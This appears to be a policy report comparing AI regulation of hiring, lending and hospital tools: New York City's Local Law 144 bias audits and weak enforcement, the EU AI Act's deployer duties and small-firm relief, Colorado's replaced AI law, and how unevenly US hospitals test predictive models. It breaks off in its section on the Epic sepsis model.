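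The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. According to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), it was the first law of its kind in the United States. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays and two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules.

### Which tools count and who may audit them

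The law and its rules, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), apply to software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to give each candidate a score, label, ranking or recommendation. With these techniques, the computer works out part of the method itself, such as which details in a CV predict success. The law does not cover spreadsheets or programs that only transcribe interviews.

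The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the department's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two shops buy the same program. One bases 60% of its decision on the program's score and 40% on an interview, and the other reverses those weights. Only the first shop needs an audit, although the program may be equally unfair to applicants at both.

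The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

Auditors normally use records of the tool's results for real applicants, and they may pool records from several employers. An employer must contribute its own records unless it has never used the tool, in which case it can rely entirely on other employers' records. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful result, the auditor may use test data instead.

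The law has no exemption for small employers, so their main relief is being able to share an audit with other employers. A restaurant with a dozen staff can rely on an audit that the vendor arranged for all its customers, but the published figures may then contain little or nothing about the restaurant's own use of the tool.

### What employers must publish

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for six months after it last uses the tool.

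An employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use such a tool and which qualities the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum for a year at $547,500, or $1,500 a day. A federal discrimination case could cost a large company much more.

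### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The main result is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
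| Women | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups, and again for combinations of sex and race, such as Asian women. A full set has 23 ratios.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method is harming a group, a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is below 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the sample audits in the city's own rules, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer that published this figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

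The "culture fit" tool scores applicants but does not select them. For such tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The published ratio would be 1.00, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

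### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio is a valid measure of how evenly a tool selects from different groups, but it does not measure whether the tool recognises people who can do the job. A program that picked a fifth of applicants by lottery would select about 200 of the 1,000 men and 200 of the 1,000 women. Its impact ratio would be about 1.0, better than that of the tool in the table, although it would be useless for hiring. A tool could also select men and women at the same rate while choosing the best-qualified men and the worst-qualified women.

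Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function and calculated the ratios from those scores. Such an audit would produce reassuring figures for almost any tool.

The required calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish a complete audit of a tool that rejects most disabled, pregnant or older applicants. The omission of age is serious because the first American settlement over bias in hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. An impact ratio for sex or race might not have revealed that problem.

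Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's sample audit of a CV-screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The auditor could have omitted it, because only 17 of the more than 2,500 applicants were in that group. The city had a reason for this exception, since one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. But Wright and colleagues found that auditors had used the exception to omit a fifth of all ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. Auditors must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for an omitted group, so readers can work out the ratio themselves. Auditors could also combine several years of records until the group was large enough for a reliable ratio.

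Missing information can matter even more. In the same sample audit, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, but 250 people had no recorded sex or race. If all 250 had been Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio would have been 0.51.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%. 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the others.

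### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University act as job seekers. The students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice, including 11 that had both.

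The students therefore found audits for about 5% of employers, but the other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. Some did not use such a tool, or used one in a way that fell outside the definition. Others may never have heard of the law, still been looking for an auditor, or hidden the audit where the students did not find it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied but not those that have failed to comply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

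The sample was not typical of the city either. It consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, and 124 of them had no vacancy in New York at the time.

Later searches found more audits, but not many. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report they cite. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the 2% figure doesn't measure compliance, but it is hard to believe that so few large companies let a program do most of the screening. The law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool, yet of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

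The law was also supposed to let applicants avoid tools they distrusted. They would first have to find the audit, but the trained students often failed to find it after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. None of the reports Wright and colleagues read contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, two consultants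 whose firm carries out bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

Complaints were always likely to be rare, because rejected applicants seldom know that a program scored them, and even more rarely know how much weight the employer gave the score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving such matters as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. An outside audit thus gave little protection when the officials checking it did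 not know what to look for. Researchers had found the 32 companies through their published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why complaints were so rare. Without doing either, the department had little reason to be confident that most employers were complying.

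Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to start investigations on its own. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department could do so but rarely did. If the Comptroller was right, the city could improve enforcement without changing the law.

The department has since gained money and staff. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became its commissioner around the start of 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's November advice to clients, describes a bigger budget and a new research division for complex investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

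The City Council also began an oversight hearing on AI in October, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city is moving from warnings about AI to a more concrete strategy for protecting workers and consumers.

### Why so few employers publish an audit

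The narrow definition and employers' freedom to decide whether it covers them probably explain much of the low numbers. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, and 26 replies are too few to represent the rest. But nobody outside a company can check such a claim, because it depends on how much weight managers give to a score. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

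Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer does with it. Both shops with the same program would then need an audit. The law would also cover some employers that barely look at the score, but it would be much easier for an inspector to establish whether a tool produces scores than how much a manager relies on them.

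Legal risk is a second explanation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a lawyer would want the ratio for a federal discrimination case. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 can publish it and risk a lawsuit, or keep quiet and risk a small fine that few employers have had reason to expect. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers with bad results kept them private.

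The later collection of audits makes this explanation look less complete. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are closer than they seem, because an audit can contain 23 or more ratios and is counted if even one is low. Even so, many employers published a result that a lawyer could use against them, so legal risk cannot have deterred everyone.

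Weak enforcement makes both of these problems worse. Employers would be more cautious about declaring themselves exempt if they expected the department to ask how they used their software, and withholding a bad audit would be riskier. But stricter enforcement alone would still leave inspectors arguing with each employer about how much weight it gave a score, so it would work better with a register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city publish all audits in one place. The city could also require employers that claim an exemption to declare which software they use and why the law does not cover it, because a false declaration would be easier to punish than a failure to post an audit.

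### What a fuller audit would have changed

A fuller audit could fix many faults in the published figures. It could cover age and disability, use the employer's real cut-off instead of the median, and give a range for each ratio to allow for missing data. It could also test whether the tool's scores predict how well people do the job, a test the lottery would fail. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Stricter rules on these points would make audits easier to compare.

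Requiring a longer audit would not have made more employers publish. A longer audit costs more, so employers would have had a stronger reason to decide that their tools were exempt. It would also have contained more evidence for a lawsuit, although proof that the tool picked good workers might have helped the employer's defence. The department, which found one problem where the Comptroller found 17, would have had longer documents to check.

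Employers would also have struggled to do a fuller audit. Most of them rent their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. The city placed the duty on employers because it can regulate them, whereas many vendors are based elsewhere.

The city could also add a pass mark. If it banned tools with a ratio below 0.8, an employer could no longer publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. But the lottery would still pass, and employers with bad results would have even more reason to keep them private or claim an exemption. The city would therefore need the register and the wider definition as well.

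Few British firms took up Cyber Essentials, but it was voluntary for most of them. New York made its short audit compulsory and, as far as anyone can tell, still did not achieve wide coverage.

### The case for a simple public number

The law's defenders can fairly answer that its worst problems lie in who has to publish, and that the calculation works. The calculation needs only counts of applicants and selections, which many employers already have. An auditor does not need access to the model, and different auditors should get the same result from the same data. The formula is simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their auditing company built to run the city's tests. They present their work as help for other cities and states that want similar laws, although they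 also found problems with the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data.

Even so, auditors did not apply the formula consistently. The official definition compares every group with the most selected one, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A regulator could correct this with a standard form and a clearer instruction, which is much easier than deciding what makes a hiring tool "fair".

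Publication has also had some benefits. Researchers could compare more than 100 audits and find the random scores, missing data and wrong comparisons only because employers had to post their results online. If employers had filed the audits privately, the city might still believe they were sound.

Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues conclude that the law is achieving its "first steps". They think it is most likely to work by making employers record what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Its New York applicants no longer risk rejection by a biased program, but they may still face biased recruiters, and no law requires the company to publish an impact ratio for recruiters' decisions.

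## Lighter duties for smaller firms in the European Union and Colorado

New York's hiring law has no exemption for small employers, but the European Union and Colorado have both passed laws with lighter duties for smaller firms. EU law mainly reduces paperwork for small firms that develop AI, while firms that use AI have almost the same duties whatever their size. Colorado's 2024 law would have excused small firms that use AI from some duties, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

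### What a deployer must do under the AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan.

Providers do most of the technical work. They must control the quality of their training data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for keeping the product up to standard. They must also show that the system meets the Act's requirements, though an outsider seldom checks this. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the only Annex III systems that independent bodies currently assess are biometric ones, such as face recognition, so the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses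 its own compliance.

Deployers have a separate list of duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous, and report serious incidents immediately;
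- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them;
- use the provider's information in any data protection assessment they have to carry out;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Public authorities must also register their use of a system, and may not use one that is missing from the EU's database.

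*Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that the provider builds the tools for human oversight and the deployer finds the people to do it. Neither can do the other's part. A vendor, for example, cannot know which loan officer has time to check refusals.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, these include public bodies and private firms that provide public services, such as education or healthcare. They also include any firm that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

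- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system may affect;
- what harm it could do them;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the national authority. The deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider.

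This duty depends on how the system is used, not on the size of the firm. A lender with 20 staff must write an assessment before using AI to score borrowers, but a department store with 20,000 staff does not need one before using AI to rank job applicants.

Neither article requires a deployer to have an independent auditor compare a system's selection rates or scores across groups, or to publish the results, as New York requires of employers. The Digital Omnibus allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary, but states that they have no obligation to look for it.

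Even without such tests, many firms would struggle to prove that they had done what the law requires. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma reports that the organisations he had assessed, about a dozen, often had no complete list of their AI systems and no written reason for treating a system as high-risk or not. Many pointed to an organisational chart when he asked who oversaw the system. They could not show that their record-keeping rules covered the system's logs, or say at what point they would switch it off. The sample is small, and Sharma's company sells such assessments. Most of these gaps take little technical skill to fill, and he advises firms with few resources to start with the list of systems.

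### What smaller firms get

EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. According to the Council of the European Union, a "small mid-cap" can be three times as large, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

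The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, extends some of the SMEs' relief to mid-caps. Its recitals justify this on the grounds that mid-caps face similar administrative burdens and that a growing firm should not suddenly become subject to all the rules for large companies. The table draws on the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission's *Article 62* page on support for SMEs, and the rules on fines in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*.

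| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since the Omnibus |
| Simplified quality management system | Yes, if the firm has no partner or linked enterprises (only the smallest firms before the Omnibus) | No, but the system must be proportionate to the firm's size |
| Lower fees for an outside assessment | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, since the Omnibus, except for practices the Act bans |
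| Template questionnaire for the rights assessment | Yes, as for every deployer | Yes, as for every deployer |

Only providers get the relief on documentation, quality management and fees. A small firm that merely uses a high-risk system gets a lower maximum fine and can use the same questionnaire as a large firm. Member states must also offer training and advice suited to SMEs and deployers. An adviser quoted in PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* says the core requirements "are not waived" for small firms.

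### Relief from paperwork and relief from protection

Some relief lets a firm prove the same thing in fewer words or at lower cost. Other relief removes a protection that an applicant, patient or worker would otherwise have had, such as a check on the system before anyone uses it. A legislator can describe both as simplification, so each change is worth testing separately.

The simplified documentation appears to reduce paperwork for small providers. They must still cover every element of the full documentation, but can do so on a form that the Commission has to design and outside assessors must accept. Much will depend on how detailed the form is. If it replaced a table of error rates for men and women with a box marked "tested for bias", deployers would lose information they need for their own rights assessments.

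The simpler quality system similarly passes the test, because the law forbids the Commission's guidelines on it from affecting the level of protection. The condition about linked enterprises also stops a large group from using a small subsidiary to get the relief. Lower assessment fees save money without removing a check, but they don't help the provider of a credit-scoring system, who needs no outside assessor.

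The questionnaire for the rights assessment should also save work without removing a safeguard. Under the Omnibus, deployers can copy or refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment, so they do not have to describe the same system twice. A careless deployer might paste in text that does not answer the question, but it has to send the completed questionnaire to the authority, which can then object.

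Fines are harder to classify, because a lower fine leaves the duty in place but gives the firm less reason to comply. A large firm that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs and mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two. For banned practices, the figures are €35 million and 7%, and only SMEs get the lower limit. The firms in this table are invented.

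| Firm and annual turnover | Maximum for a breach of Article 26 | Maximum for a banned practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lender with 20 staff, €4 million | €120,000 | €280,000 |
| Mid-cap, €120 million | €3.6 million | €35 million |
| Large bank, €20 billion | €600 million | €1.4 billion |

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is 3% of turnover for all three firms. Before the Omnibus, the mid-cap's maximum was €15 million, or 12.5% of its turnover. The lower limit therefore gives small firms the same maximum as the bank relative to turnover, and a €15 million fine would close the lender anyway. Oddly, this fine applies to breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a rights assessment depends largely on national law.

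Two changes for firms of every size slightly reduce protection. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. This is still stricter on firms than the European Commission's proposal, which would have made governments responsible for promoting this knowledge instead. The change mainly affects systems that are not high-risk, because deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent people to oversee them. The Omnibus also shortens the public register entry for an Annex III system that its provider does not consider high-risk. The provider must still document its reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them.

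### The postponement

The Omnibus removes far more protection by delaying the high-risk rules. Most duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later. For AI in Annex I products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other help, but the final text sets fixed dates.

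The case for a delay was reasonable, because a small provider cannot easily build a product to an unfinished standard. But the delay also covers duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell its workers about a system or a lender's duty to name the person who can overrule a refusal. The legislators could have let these duties begin on time.

Some systems will stay exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the provider can keep selling the same model after the date, as long as it sold at least one unit before. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the system fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private deployers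 have no such deadline.

The delay and the exception for older systems apply to firms of every size. Although the Omnibus is presented partly as help for small businesses, most of the protection it removes is lost at large firms as well as small ones.

### One credit-scoring system at two lenders

Suppose a lender with 20 staff and 2,000 applicants a year buys the same credit-scoring system as a large bank with 2 million applicants a year. The vendor puts the system on the market in 2028, so the high-risk rules apply in full. Both buyers are deployers, and the law firm Freshfields confirms that anyone who uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness must carry out the rights assessment.

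| Duty | Lender with 20 staff | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Competent, trained people with authority to act | The same |
| Notice to applicants | Required | Required |
| Rights assessment | Required, with the template | Required, with the template |
| Monitoring | Under the AI Act, unless EU financial rules on internal governance apply to the lender | The bank's existing governance rules count instead |
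| Logs | At least six months | Kept with the bank's other financial records |
| Maximum fine under Article 26 | €120,000 | €600 million |

Apart from the fine, the main differences are in monitoring and records, where the bank has lighter duties than the small lender. The bank already has to follow EU rules on internal governance, and under the Act, following them replaces a separate monitoring system. The small lender gets the same treatment only if those rules apply to it too. Otherwise, it has to set up monitoring from scratch.

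The vendor's relief depends on its own size, not on how many people its customers put at risk by using the product. If it has 30 staff, it can use the simplified documentation even though its product scores more than 2 million people a year.

The same duty can also achieve much less at a small firm. Suppose 2% of applicants belong to a particular ethnic minority, and the lender sees 40 of them a year while the bank sees 40,000. If the lender refused 12 of its 40 and had expected to refuse 10, the difference could easily be chance. Making the lender run its own bias test would cost it money and protect hardly anyone. The vendor could learn much more by combining the results of all its customers, as auditors may do in New York.

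If the vendor had instead launched the system in November 2027 and never changed its design significantly, neither buyer would have any of the duties in the table. Their applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

### Colorado's exemption for small deployers

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. It also required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

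A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees, or the equivalent in part-time staff, did not need its own impact assessment, risk management programme or public statement about its systems. But it could not train the system on its own data, and it had to use the system for the purposes the developer disclosed and let consumers see any suitable impact assessment the developer had given it. It still had to take reasonable care and tell people about the system.

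Small deployers could rely on the developer's assessment only if they neither retrained the system on their own records nor put it to a new use. These conditions were sensible because the assessment would be of little use after either change. The exemption moved the job of assessing the system to the developer, the firm best able to do it. However, if the developer did it poorly, every small customer could have failed to notice.

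The threshold was less sensible, because it counted only employees. An online lender with 45 staff could score a million applicants a year and still qualify for the lighter duties, while a bakery chain with 60 staff that used AI to hire two people a year could not. The EU's definition of an SME also limits turnover or assets, which would exclude some firms that have few employees but do a lot of business.

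### How Colorado replaced the law

Nobody found out how the exemption would work in practice. The state delayed the law from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser said that he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

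The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May and that the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law replaces the 2024 law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

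The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments for firms of every size. A deployer must tell people that it uses an automated system in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the available evidence and may not simply defer to the system. Deployers must keep records for three years.

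The new law is also broader than New York's in one respect, because it applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. Colorado's law would cover both of the New York shops that bought the same hiring program, including the one that gives the score only 40% of the weight.

Enforcement is fairly lenient. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a correctable violation before taking action. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. According to LawFuel, the attorney general does not plan to enforce the law immediately.

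Dropping the impact assessments removed a protection as well as paperwork. An assessment might have revealed a fault before the system refused anyone, whereas an explanation comes after the decision and concerns only one person. A woman whom a lender turns down can learn that the system gave weight to her short work history, but not that it approved men with the same history. The new rights will still help people in ways that an impact assessment would not. For example, if the system has confused her with another borrower, she can have the mistake corrected.

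LawFuel reports that the new law conditionally exempts employers with 40 or fewer staff, down from 50, but advises firms to check this against the final text. The law also eases smaller firms' duties indirectly, by requiring deployers to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank with a complaints department could hardly call a review unreasonable, but a lender with 20 staff might, and its applicants would then lose a safeguard that the bank's applicants have. The EU's rule on human oversight has no such exception.

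### Fixed costs and the size of the harm

Small firms have a good argument that compliance costs them more per person. Much of the work is the same whether a firm uses a system on a hundred people or a million, since somebody has to read the instructions, write the assessment and set up the logs. If compliance cost the 20-person lender €30,000 a year and the bank, with its more complicated organisation, €300,000 (invented figures), the lender would spend €15 per applicant and the bank 15 cents. The lender might give up the system, charge more for loans or leave the market to the bank.

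In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), the trade body ACT says it told policymakers that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and it welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of its members' concerns. The European Commission cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which argued that EU regulation burdens SMEs and mid-caps proportionally more than larger firms.

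The recitals of the Omnibus refer to a heavier burden than expected and a risk of much higher costs, but they don't estimate what a small AI provider or deployer would pay. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a simpler form would only save a firm a few days' work or would keep it from giving up a system altogether.

The argument against relief by size is that harm depends on how a firm uses a system, not on how many people work there. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage loses as much at a small lender as at a large one. The AI Act largely follows this reasoning, since it defines high risk by the system's purpose and gives deployers of all sizes the same main duties. The Council of the European Union likewise says that support for mid-caps must uphold a high level of consumer protection.

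Supporters of relief can reply that a small firm usually harms fewer people. If the scoring system wrongly refused 1% of applicants, that would be 20 people a year at the lender and 20,000 at the bank. This is a reason to inspect the bank first, but it does not justify excusing all small lenders, because a thousand lenders of that size would together wrongly refuse as many people as the bank.

Firms with few staff can usually afford less, so it makes sense to give them simpler forms, free advice and assessments they can share with others. But their software can affect many people, particularly when it does most of the work. Applicants at a small lender still need to know that a program scored them, and to be able to reach someone who can overrule it.

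## How American hospitals with unequal means test AI

American hospitals range from university centres with their own data scientists to remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds. Many run the same software to predict which patients will become seriously ill. In national surveys, hospitals have reported whether they test this software on their own patients, so the evidence on how money affects testing is better for hospitals than for small lenders or shops.

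### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of infection or of missing an appointment. Of these hospitals, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic health record system. Only 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had checked for bias.

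Hospitals tested AI more often if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. Building a model may not itself lead to more testing, though, since a hospital that can build one already has the staff and data to test it.

The newest federal figures on testing come from a 2024 survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of it for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures are much higher than Nong and colleagues' partly because they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

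The table shows how the 2024 results varied. The last three columns show shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI, and they appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

| Hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
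| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |

Independence makes more difference than size. Small hospitals are only nine percentage points behind large ones on accuracy, while independent hospitals are 35 points behind members of a system. A small hospital in a system can presumably rely on specialists at headquarters. The gap between independent hospitals and system members was 22 points in 2023, and it grew because system members tested more while independent hospitals did not. (Probably fewer than 200 independent hospitals in the sample used predictive AI, so their own small fall, from 44% to 41%, may be chance.)

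Independent hospitals also use less AI, which limits the harm. About 22% of all independent hospitals use predictive AI without having tested most of it (0.37 × 0.59), compared with 21% of system members (0.86 × 0.24). If independent hospitals adopted AI at the same rate as system members but tested no more of it, that share would rise to about 51%.

The survey relies on self-report, usually by the hospital's chief information officer. Fifteen percent of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Tests on data from anywhere in the health system also counted, so a rural hospital could answer "yes" based on a test at a university hospital 100 miles away.

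Hospitals have since adopted generative AI, which writes text, very quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use of generative AI was drafting clinical notes from recordings of consultations. Other things being equal, the smallest remote hospitals, known as critical access hospitals, were eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. The paper doesn't cover testing, so it is unclear whether these hospitals check the notes any better than they check predictions.

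### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

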